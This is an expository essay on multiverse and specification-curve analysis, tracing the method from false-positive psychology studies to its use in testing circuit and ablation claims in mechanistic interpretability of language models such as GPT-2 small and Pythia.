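# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis for interpretability claims

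## Multiverse analysis and the interpretability claims it would test

Multiverse analysis means running every defensible version of an analysis and reporting all the results, instead of choosing one. Psychologists and statisticians developed it in the mid-2010s in response to selective reporting and to published findings that other teams could not replicate. A closely related method, specification-curve analysis, plots such results in sorted order so that readers can see which analytic choices produced which answers.

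Since 2025, researchers have begun to apply these methods, or parts of them, to mechanistic interpretability, which explains the behaviour of neural networks in terms of their internal components. The evidence is still preliminary. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, set up 15,840 versions of one such analysis, but only for one small model on one task. Most experience with these methods still comes from the social sciences, where the problem they address is easiest to see.

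### How honest analysts get false results

Turning raw measurements into a result takes many small decisions: whether to collect more data, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare, and what to control for. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called these choices researcher degrees of freedom. Many of them have no single right answer. They reviewed roughly 30 articles in one journal and found different rules for excluding reaction times that seemed too fast to be real. Some authors dropped the fastest 2.5 percent, some dropped anything more than two standard deviations from the mean, and others dropped anything faster than 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. An analyst can justify any of these rules, and can try several and keep the one that "worked" without feeling dishonest. Simmons and colleagues attributed this habit to ambiguity combined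 with the desire to find a result.

Simmons and colleagues used a simulation to measure how far flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate. By convention, a result counts as significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when no effect exists. A single test fixed in advance should therefore give a false positive on pure noise about one time in twenty. The simulation generated 15,000 samples of pure noise, with two groups of 20 observations each in the basic set-up, and gave an imaginary researcher some freedom in analysing them.

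| What the researcher may vary | Samples with at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Dropping any one of three conditions, or none | 12.6% |
| Outcome measures and extra observations | 14.4% |
| Outcome measures, extra observations and gender | 30.9% |
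| All four | 60.7% |

In the simulation, a researcher who uses all four freedoms gets a false positive more than half the time, and the simulation leaves out other common freedoms, such as excluding some participants.

The same paper includes a real experiment with an impossible result. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or an instrumental piece, and the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). The short write-up was truthful, but it omitted that the full sample was 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, that the students answered ten further questions, and that the experimenters checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. The result also depended on controlling for the age of each student's father, without which p rose to 0.33.

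Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that flexible analysis choices can raise the false-positive rate even when a researcher runs only one test. An analyst who fixes the analysis choices $\phi$ before seeing the data $y$ computes the test $T(y;\phi)$. One who tries many sets of choices computes $T(y;\phi_j)$ for many different $j$ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead compute $T(y;\phi(y))$, a single test whose details depend on what the data look like. A p-value depends on what would have happened with other data. If other data would have led the analyst to a different test that was also significant, the chance of a false positive is above 5 percent, even though the analyst never ran that test.

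One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, who reported that ovulation made single women more liberal and less religious and had the opposite effect on women in committed relationships. Gelman and Loken point out that the theory would also have fitted the reverse pattern, or the same shift in both groups. The definition of peak fertility was also open to choice, since Durante's team used days 7 to 14 of the cycle and a similar study in the same journal that year used days 6 to 14. To researchers looking at their own data, each such choice can seem like the only sensible one.

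Gelman and Loken argue that the evidence for the findings they criticise is weaker than it looks, not that the findings are false. They also say that the problem would be minor with large real effects, large samples and precise measurement. In interpretability, an analyst can often run thousands of prompts through a model easily, so chance is less of a concern than in a study of 20 students. But more prompts don't remove the analyst's choices. If two methods of analysis give different answers, a bigger sample makes both answers more precise without resolving the disagreement.

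### The multiverse and the specification curve

Steegen et al. (2016) took the same fertility study and ran the analyses that its authors could also have run. Durante's team had surveyed 275 women about religion, and then another 502 about religion and politics. Steegen et al. found five points at which someone had to make a decision before the answers were ready for analysis:

- which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility (five options)
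- how to estimate the start of the next period (two options in the first survey, three in the second)
- how to separate single women from women in relationships (three)
- whether and how to exclude irregular cycles (three)
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two)

Where possible, they took the options from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, which makes it hard to call the alternatives unreasonable. The options combine to give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 data sets for the first survey and 270 for the second. Excluding 60 inconsistent combinations from each left 120 and 210.

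The published analysis of the first survey had found that fertility and relationship status jointly affected religiosity (p = 0.012). Only 7 of the 120 data sets gave a significant result, and the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, much as they would be if there were no effect. In the second survey, the effect was significant in 42 percent of the 210 data sets for religiosity, 49 percent for social attitudes, 46 percent for voting preference and 57 percent for campaign donations. It was significant in 8 percent for fiscal attitudes, where the original authors had not claimed an effect.

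For the outcomes near one half, the pattern of results is more useful than the percentage. One survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or an attached one. The effect on social attitudes was reliably significant when Steegen et al. counted these women as single, as in the original study, but reliably nonsignificant when they counted them as attached. A better-worded question would have removed that choice and shrunk the two multiverses to 40 and 70 data sets. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse, and they think the proper response to a mixed result is to improve the theory or the measurement until fewer options remain defensible.

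Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, does not make a multiverse analysis unnecessary. It stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data, but the result still comes from one combination of choices. If some of those choices were arbitrary, readers cannot see how much the result depended on them.

A multiverse covers only the choices that somebody thought to list, and it may miss many others. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data, then coded the decisions each team had made. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on analytic flexibility, reports that those decisions left 95.2 percent of the variance in the results unexplained.

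Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the 2011 simulation, independently developed a similar remedy. They posted it as *Specification Curve* (2015) the year before Steegen et al. appeared in print; the journal version is Simonsohn et al. (2020). The analyst first identifies the set of reasonable specifications, where a specification is one complete set of analysis choices. A specification is reasonable if it is a sensible test of the research question, is expected to be statistically valid, and does not duplicate another. The analyst then plots the estimated effect from every specification in order of size, above a chart that marks the choices behind each estimate, and finally runs a joint statistical test over the whole set. The researchers tried the method on three published findings, about discrimination against distinctively Black names and about the death tolls of hurricanes with female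 names, and judged one finding robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

The two proposals overlap enough that one vocabulary covers both. Each choice the analyst must make is an axis, and the options for that choice are its levels. In the fertility study, relationship status is an axis with three levels. The multiverse is the set of all defensible specifications for one claim, together with their results, and the specification curve is a plot of them.

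### What a multiverse is for

Researchers run multiverses for different reasons, and a set of specifications that suits one may be useless for another. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, distinguishes critique, persuasion and inference. Gelman, who also co-wrote Steegen et al. (2016), considers critique the original purpose. A critic asks what the researchers in a particular study might plausibly have done instead and what results they would have got. The range of options can be specific to those researchers, as it was when Steegen et al. drew on Durante's earlier papers. It can also include analyses that answer slightly different questions, if the researchers might have tried them.

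Researchers can also use a multiverse to persuade, by running it on their own claim to answer objections before anyone raises them. Rohrer did this in a study of birth order and narrow personality traits such as risk taking. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference between siblings. This approach works only if the results mostly agree and sceptics accept the list of options, which they often don't. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski used specification curves to argue that the link between adolescents' well-being and their use of digital technology is small. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of the choices, ran their own curves on the same three data sets, and reported a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

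The most ambitious purpose is inference, where the analyst does not know the answer and hopes to find it through the multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues are doubtful. All the specifications would have to target the same estimand, the quantity being estimated, because different questions need not have the same answer. Readers also tend to mistakenly treat the most frequent result as the most probable one, even though an analyst can make any result more frequent by adding more specifications that resemble each other. Rohrer and colleagues still think a multiverse analysis is worth doing, provided nobody gives its results too much weight.

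The same differences apply to a claim about a neural network. Someone auditing a published claim should vary the choices its authors could have made differently. A team defending its own claim needs a list of specifications that its critics would accept. A researcher who wants to find out how the network works has the hardest job, because every specification has to measure the same thing.

### What interpretability researchers measure

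A language model such as GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, converts each word or word fragment of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each word separately. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Finally, the model gives every candidate for the next word a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and the graph of the model that Mahale uses has 32,491 connections.

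A circuit is a subgraph of these components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example concerns indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into 7 classes. They reported that three numerical criteria supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

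Most evidence for circuits comes from ablation, in which the researcher replaces an internal activation to remove the information it carries and observes how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, the activation's average over many prompts, or its value from the model's run on a different prompt. This last method is called activation patching, or resample ablation. For the IOI prompt, the researcher could run the model on "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", save one head's activation, and insert it into the run on the original prompt. If the output then favors "Mary" less, that head carried information about which name to give.

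Faithfulness, one of the criteria that Wang and colleagues used, measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task. Researchers compute it by ablating everything outside the circuit. Suppose the full model's logit for "Mary" exceeds its logit for "John" by 4, and the gap is 3 with only the circuit intact. On this measure, the circuit recovers 75 percent of the behaviour.

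Researchers use other tools to study what activations contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. In symbols, $x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and each $f_i$ is the strength of that feature, with most $f_i$ equal to zero. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted.

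### Five choices behind one claim

Suppose an analyst studies the IOI prompt and concludes that an attention head moves the name to the output. This is a causal claim, so the analyst tests it by ablating the head, and must first choose an ablation type. Setting the head's output to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own, and that alone may make the network perform worse. Replacing the head's output with its average over IOI prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common. If the replacement comes from a run on another prompt, the result depends on which prompt the analyst picked.

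Next the analyst needs a metric for the harm. Two natural ones are the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" and the probability of "Mary". These can give different results. If the ablation lowers both logits by the same amount, the difference stays the same, but the probability of "Mary" falls as other words become more probable.

Neither measurement shows that the head moves *the name*. It might instead pass on a signal against "John", which would help just as much. To check, the analyst could use a sparse autoencoder to look for the name in the activations, which requires choosing a layer and a dictionary. The head's contribution is easier to isolate right after the head than some layers later, when other components have added theirs. One dictionary may have a feature for "Mary", while another has only a feature for women's first names.

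The fifth choice is the prompt template, which can invalidate the whole claim. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct answer is "Mary", the second name. A head that always copies the second name would appear to succeed on this template. It would fail on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is still the answer but comes first.

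Three ablation types, two metrics, three layers, two dictionaries and four templates make 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 144 specifications for one sentence about one head. A reader who sees only one result cannot know how the other 143 came out. The specifications also may not all test the same claim, since a drop in the probability of "Mary" and the presence of a "Mary" feature are different facts about the model.

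## Stating the claim so that every analysis tests it

Ablating a head and searching for a "Mary" feature can give different results about the head without contradiction, because they test different claims. The first task is therefore to choose a single estimand that all specifications share.

"This head moves the name to the output" is too vague to be an estimand. A more precise estimand is the drop in the average logit gap between the right and the wrong name when the analyst replaces the head's output at the last word with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names. The average covers IOI prompts in both name orders. This definition fixes the type of prompt, the intervention, the outcome and the way of averaging. The analyst can still vary the names in the prompts and the unrelated names used for the replacement without changing the question. An analyst who also wants to vary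 the intervention or the outcome has to explain why the answer should stay the same.

### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain choices

Steegen et al. and Simonsohn and colleagues tell analysts to vary the choices that are arbitrary or reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that neither team explains in any depth how to recognise such choices, and that mistakes in identifying them multiply quickly. If a multiverse has five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only 1 of the 32 specifications uses the better option throughout. With three options per choice, it is 1 in 243. The median result then mostly reflects poor analyses, but the number of them makes the exercise look thorough.

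Options can be non-equivalent because one measures the same thing more reliably than another. In Orben and Przybylski's study of digital technology and well-being, one questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, so roughly 80 percent of the variation in its scores was signal and the rest was noise. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from it has a reliability of only 0.14, and a set of four items 0.39. The study's multiverse included more than 15,000 such shortened measures. Noise weakens correlations, so these specifications would tend to pull the overall result towards zero.

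Analysis options can also estimate different effects. In a study of exercise and blood pressure, an estimate that controls for body weight excludes any benefit that comes through weight loss, while an estimate without that control includes it. Two options may also estimate the same effect with different precision. A nonsignificant result from the less precise one is then only weak evidence against a result from the other.

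Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions by what the analyst knows about such differences. In a Type E decision (equivalence), the analyst has good reason to expect the options to be practically equivalent, and the multiverse can include them all. In a Type N decision (non-equivalence), some options are better justified than others, so the analyst should not treat the choice as arbitrary. In a Type U decision (uncertainty), the analyst cannot tell whether the options are equivalent, or suspects they differ but doesn't know which is better. Del Giudice and Gangestad still recommend a multiverse for Type U decisions, but only as exploration. Rohrer and colleagues expect these decisions to be common, because researchers are often unsure of the causal model behind their data.

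In a 2025 letter to *PNAS*, the sociologist Katrin Auspurg made a related criticism after reanalysing a set of multiverse analyses in political science that had reported large variation in results. As Rohrer and colleagues summarise the letter, once she chose a clear estimand, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation. The original spread had come partly from uncertainty about which question was being asked. According to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), she also objected to crossing options mechanically and then selecting models by how well they fit the data. In 2021, Auspurg and Brüderl had examined a project in which many teams analysed the same data, and found that the results varied much less after they dropped the analyses that did not plausibly share an estimand.

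A reasonable reply to Auspurg is that researchers disagree about theory and measurement, and if one of them keeps only the models she considers justified, the multiverse can no longer show how much that disagreement matters. This seems right where experts disagree about how to estimate one quantity. But it doesn't justify comparing two different quantities, which could differ even if everyone agreed on the theory.

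Del Giudice and Gangestad wrote for psychologists, so applying their types to neural networks takes some judgement. For a causal claim about a head or a circuit, one plausible sorting is:

| Choice | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which names fill the prompt template | Equivalent | No theory favours one draw of names over another |
| Number of prompts | Non-equivalent | More prompts give a more precise estimate |
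| Logit difference or probability | Non-equivalent | The two can move separately when other words become more likely |
| Ablation or probe | Non-equivalent | Ablation tests whether the model uses information, a probe whether it is present |
| Ablating connections or whole components | Non-equivalent | A circuit defined by its connections makes no claim about the components' other connections |
| Order of the names in the prompt | Uncertain | The model may handle the two orders differently |
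| Choice of sparse autoencoder | Uncertain | Dictionaries may differ in quality, and the analyst may not know which is better |
| Zero, mean or resample ablation | Uncertain | The answer depends on what the claim says the circuit must do |

Some of these entries would change with the claim. If a researcher claims only that a head matters for prompts in one name order, prompts in the other order don't test that claim. The row on connections follows Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), who advise in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit specified as a set of connections should be tested by ablating connections. They found no similarly general answer for which type of ablation to use.

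### A circuit that changes with the ablation

Miller and colleagues studied the ablation problem in models whose workings they knew in full. They used Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model, X-Proportion, reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x. For "xabx", the output at the last position is one half.

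The model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, but the program uses only the input, the first MLP, the second layer's head and the output. Roughly, the MLP marks each x, and the head averages those marks over the positions up to the current one. To do this, the head needs each character's position in the string, which it gets through a direct connection from the input. The model uses no other information from that connection.

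Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on how the analyst ablates it:

1. With zero ablation, the analyst replaces everything on the connection with zeros. The head loses the positions and can no longer average over the right characters. The connection is therefore part of the circuit.
2. With resample ablation, the analyst replaces the values on the connection with those from a run on another string, such as "bxxa". The characters are different, but the third position is still the third position, so the head receives exactly the positional information it had before. The output stays the same, and the circuit can do without the connection.

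Conmy and colleagues (2023) had used this model to compare three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. Their own algorithm, ACDC, goes through the connections one by one and removes those whose ablation barely changes the output. Subnetwork probing and head importance scoring learn or estimate how much each component matters. All three use or approximate resample ablation, but Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit as the set of connections needed under zero ablation, so the algorithms seemed to miss part of it.

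Miller and colleagues adapted the other two algorithms to score connections, as ACDC already did, and compared all three with the set of connections needed under resample ablation. Each algorithm recovered that circuit perfectly, and did so again on a second compiled model that reverses its input. Most of the algorithms' apparent weakness came from a mismatch between two definitions of the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task.

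### Should the ablation type vary?

On one reading of this result, the ablation type is a nuisance to vary and average over, like any other arbitrary choice. Published claims usually take the form "the model does this task with these heads", without naming the ablation, and readers take them as claims about the network. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies on six features of their ablation methods and found that no two used the same combination. They also showed that the faithfulness score of the IOI circuit is sensitive to such choices. If teams choose their ablation out of habit, the ablation type is a researcher degree of freedom, and a reader would want to know whether the result holds under a different ablation.

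On the other reading, the ablation type is part of the claim, and each type needs its own multiverse. X-Proportion is the best argument for this. If half of a multiverse used zero ablation and the other half resample ablation, the positional connection would appear in half of the circuits. Every circuit would be correct for its ablation type, and nothing about the model would be uncertain, but a reader would conclude that the evidence was evenly split. Miller and colleagues draw the same distinction for the IOI task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that behavior as given and asks how the model picks the right name.

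Ablation results are harder to interpret in trained models than in compiled ones. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation tests a different claim from resample ablation because it removes information that all the prompts share, but it may also disrupt the network. If the two methods disagree about a head, the analyst can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the missing information or the disruption caused it.

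The choice of reading depends on the purpose of the multiverse. A critic can pool the ablation types, since Rohrer and colleagues count the choice of estimand as a degree of freedom. For inference, the case for separate multiverses is much stronger. The analyst can report the ablation types side by side and average only over choices within each type, such as which of several similar prompts supplies the replacement. The kind of replacement prompt matters even within one ablation type. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, point out that swapping the two names in an IOI prompt can make different heads appear necessary than altering the sentence template does.

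Separate multiverses mean more work for both author and reader, as Rohrer and colleagues complain. Economists face a similar problem with robustness checks, the extra regressions that accompany a main result. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, accepts that these regressions have different estimands and proposes a "robustness radius" to measure how far they are from the main one. The measure applies to regressions and does not carry over directly to circuits, but an analyst who suspects that two specifications have different estimands can still try to measure the difference before deciding whether to pool them.

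### When two circuits count as the same

A multiverse also needs a rule for when two results agree. This rule is fairly easy to write when the result is a single number, such as a drop in the logit gap. It is harder to write for the many specifications that return a whole circuit, because two circuits can have the same heads but different connections, or perform the same task with different components.

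Much work on circuits avoids this problem by assuming that each behaviour has one true circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, which holds that a unique or nearly unique internal mechanism implements each function. If the hypothesis is true, two very different circuits for one behaviour mean that at least one analysis is wrong. Otherwise, both circuits may be good descriptions of the same network.

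Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits work differently. Their main task was copying. The model reads a series of unrelated words, then sees the first five again and has to produce the word that followed them the first time. The rule was the same in all five conditions, but the words differed. Four conditions each used a different frequency band, from rare to very common in the models' training data, and the fifth, a control, mixed the bands in proportion to how often each word occurs. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh prompts each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

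Word frequency affected which connections ACDC kept, but most of the difference between circuits appeared even when the frequency band stayed the same. The circuits looked specialised when judged by their connections. The average Jaccard overlap between circuits from different bands was 0.76 in the smallest model and only 0.37 in the largest, and rare words gave larger circuits in the four larger models. But two circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 depending on the model. This gap was statistically reliable in all five models.

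To see whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started from the connections that all five conditions shared. They added the connections found only for one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions. Their measure, transfer efficiency, is

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the circuit's own condition}}.$$

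The gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on a circuit's own condition is near 1 if the added connections help everywhere and near 0 if they are specialised. In the largest model, the gain was 0.733 on the other conditions and 0.756 on the circuit's own, a ratio of 0.97. The smallest model had the lowest ratio, 0.81. Adding the same number of random connections produced a gain of at most 0.028. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between the fully shared core and the complete circuit.

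Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between bands. When they moved the internal state at the final position from one prompt into a run on a prompt from another band, the output of the four larger models matched the first prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time. Swaps within a band gave almost identical rates.

These tests would prove little if they could not detect different circuits. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first word of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLPs. Under the same procedure, the average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different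 rules. Transfer efficiency between rules was about −0.06, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a real difference, at least in small models built to contain one.

Makou and colleagues have strong evidence for shared computation, but "interchangeable" is slightly too strong. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92 percent on common words, while circuits found on the two more common bands scored only 72 percent on rarer words. They attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which fits their other results, but the extracted circuits still differ in what they can do. A second task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to match a subject, gave transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99 across the three word-frequency bands that they could match for word length. All the pretrained models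 came from one family.

The same study has an example of unequal precision. With resample ablation, the band-specific connections helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. With zero ablation, that advantage disappeared, and Makou and colleagues suggest that resample ablation had created it. But in the three largest models, zero ablation damaged the circuits so badly that the added connections raised accuracy by less than 0.005 on any band. With gains that small, a difference of 0.02 could not have shown up, so a multiverse analysis should not count those results as evidence of no advantage.

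A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is tested at the level of connections or components. Makou and colleagues tested the core shared by all five conditions. Across models, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 when they kept only the core's own connections, and from 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection from the same components. The second test is closer to how most circuit studies evaluate their results, but its accuracy includes the contribution of connections that the search had rejected.

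### Overlap that depends on breaking ties

Sheng and Fu's study shows how comparing circuits by their attention heads can go wrong, even though it can seem safer than comparing thousands of connections. They trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They wrote the proof rules themselves and randomised the names and irrelevant premises, so differences between circuits could not come from a change in the task. One model was dense, with all its weights free to vary. Training forced 75 percent of the other model's weights to zero. Sheng and Fu asked whether the two models used the same circuit after both went through reinforcement learning.

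For each circuit, they counted the connections that routed information through each head, took the ten heads with the highest counts, and computed the Jaccard overlap between the two models' lists. They did this for 16 matched pairs of circuits from proofs that both models got right, and for another 16 from near misses. The average overlap was 0.666 for the correct proofs and 0.554 for the near misses. Two lists of ten that share eight heads overlap by 8/12, or 0.667, so the models seemed to rely on mostly the same heads.

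However, many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by head number, lowest first. If dozens of heads tie for the last few places, this rule picks the same low-numbered heads in both models even if the models have nothing in common. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, with the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028 and 0.027. A separate analysis that scored individual weights had no ties in its top ten, and its overlap was 0.006, compared with 0.005 for random choice.

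They also compared groups of connections. The overlap was 0.163 for correct proofs and 0.142 for near misses, close to the 0.155 and 0.137 from a random baseline that took the connection scores into account. Without the baseline, the overlap would look like weak similarity, and a reader could not tell that it was close to chance. The result covers one pair of models on a synthetic task, and Sheng and Fu note that failing to beat a baseline does not prove that two circuits are unrelated.

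A coarser claim, such as one about relative circuit size, can be stable even when a claim about which heads matter is not. Sheng and Fu compared three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning and ranked them by circuit size. For each of their three kinds of circuit, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention heads.

At the most abstract level, two circuits agree if they carry out the same algorithm. Makou and colleagues found that the shared core contained most of the heads responsible for the known copying algorithm, in which one head records the previous word and a later head uses that information to find what comes next. But shared heads do not guarantee a shared algorithm, and Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) on the IOI task in which the same head kept its general role but carried different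 internal signals for different prompt templates.

The level of analysis should match the claim. If a researcher claims that a particular head belongs to the circuit, they have to report whether it does under each specification. A claim that two conditions use different mechanisms needs a transfer test, since different connections alone do not establish it. For any measure of overlap, the researcher should also state how ties are broken and how much overlap would be expected by chance.

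### Which specifications to admit

Even after the analyst settles the estimand and the level of comparison, some specifications may not test the claim, so the analyst needs a rule for which ones to admit. That rule starts from Simonsohn and colleagues' definition of a reasonable specification. Nettle, in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, likewise sees no point in showing that hundreds of bad analyses find nothing.

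The hardest question for circuit analyses is whether a circuit must perform the task to be included. Suppose the claim is that a certain head belongs to the IOI circuit, and one specification returns a circuit that almost never gives "Mary" the higher score. The head's absence from that circuit is weak evidence against the claim, because the circuit doesn't explain the behaviour. But if the claim is that fewer than 1 percent of the model's connections are enough for the task, a small circuit that fails is evidence that could refute it, and excluding such circuits would guarantee a favourable answer.

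Makou and colleagues checked their copying circuits before comparing them. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy on its own condition. Removing a circuit's connections and keeping the rest reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero for all 75, and each circuit beat 100 random circuits of the same size. They also tried a second search method, EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance. At the same size as ACDC's circuits, the EAP-IG circuits were correct on only 2 to 24 percent of prompts. Similar scores across bands would have meant little, since the circuits failed on all of them. They therefore enlarged the circuits until they recovered at least half of the full model's performance, which took 1.5 to 5 times as many connections. Even then, a circuit's advantage on its own condition was at most 4.6 percentage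 points.

The cut-off is another researcher degree of freedom. Imagine 100 circuits, 60 of which contain the head in question. All 60 recover more than 70 percent of the model's behaviour. Of the other 40, 10 also recover more than 70 percent, and 30 recover between 50 and 70 percent. A cut-off of 50 percent admits all 100 circuits, and 60 percent of them contain the head. A cut-off of 70 percent admits only 70 circuits, and 86 percent of them contain the head. An analyst could defend either cut-off, and one who has already seen the results knows which gives the more favourable result.

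Gelman and Loken described this problem for single tests, but it also applies to multiverses. Even if the analyst runs only one multiverse, the reported share of supporting specifications is biased if different results would have led to a different cut-off. Decisions about which analyses are equivalent carry the same risk. Rohrer and colleagues warn that, without preregistration, researchers may base these decisions on whether the analyses support the conclusion.

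The safest admission rules therefore use information that does not reveal the answer. Makou and colleagues set ACDC's threshold on the control condition, judging only circuit size and faithfulness, and then applied it to every band, so they could not tune it to make particular bands look different. In their two-rule experiment, they chose which models to include with a separate ablation test before searching for any circuits.

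An analyst who fixes the rule in advance can still add specifications later. Nettle recommends preregistering the main analysis and the planned alternatives, but is happy to add others afterwards if the researcher reports when they thought of them. Removing specifications calls for more caution. If an analyst later discovers that some of them contained a programming error or never tested the claim, they should report the results with and without those specifications and explain the change.

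## Analysis choices in circuit and patching studies

An analyst who has fixed the claim and the admission rule still needs a list of analysis choices to vary. Miller and colleagues break an ablation down into six choices, and there are seven more outside the ablation, including the metric and the sample of prompts. Researchers have measured the effect of many of these choices on results, usually varying one or two at a time on a few standard tasks in small models. Mahale is unusual in crossing many of them at once.

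### Six choices in every ablation

Each of the six choices has several defensible options:

- Granularity is the size of the units. The analyst can work with layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or sparse autoencoder features. It is also possible to split a head into its query and key inputs, which control where it looks, and its value input, which controls what it copies. Large units are quick to test and easy to describe, while small ones can show that only part of a head matters.
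- The component type can be a whole component, a connection, or a complete path from input to output. Ablating a whole component changes what every later component receives, so side effects are likely. Ablating a connection affects only one receiver. Paths are the most specific, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers.
- The replacement value can be zero, a mean, a resampled value, or the result of adding random noise to the input. Means and resampled values usually keep the network closer to its normal states than zero or noise does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, add a further option, the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.
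- The token positions can be all positions in the prompt or only those that the circuit specifies. Position-specific ablation is the closer test of a claim that names positions.
- The direction is either destructive or restorative. The analyst can run the model on a clean prompt and remove information, or run it on a corrupted prompt and put clean activations back.
- The set is either the circuit or everything outside it.

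Miller and colleagues surveyed six studies of particular behaviours and the paper that introduced the ACDC search algorithm. The researchers combined these options quite differently.

| Subject and year | Granularity | Component type | Value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias, 2020 | Heads, neurons | Components | Resample | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Factual recall, 2022 | Layers | Components | Resample | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
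| IOI, 2023 | Heads | Paths to find the circuit, components to test it | Mean | Specific | Destroy | Everything else |
| ACDC, 2023 | Heads, MLPs | Connections | Resample | All | Destroy | Everything else |
| Python docstrings, 2023 | Heads | Components | Resample | Specific to find the circuit, all to test it | Restore | Circuit |
| Comparing years, 2023 | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Resample | All | Destroy | Everything else |
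| Sports facts, 2023 | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Resample | Specific | Destroy | Everything else |

Direction and set together determine what the experiment tests:

| Prompt | Intervention | What a correct circuit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Ablate everything else | The behaviour remains |
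| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

Researchers have measured faithfulness both by restoring the circuit in a corrupted run and by ablating everything outside it. The second method is stricter because it blocks connections outside the circuit. With the first, information from the clean prompt can leave the circuit and reach the output through those connections. An analyst who wants one estimand should therefore fix the patching direction and the set of patched components, and run a separate multiverse for each combination they want to study.

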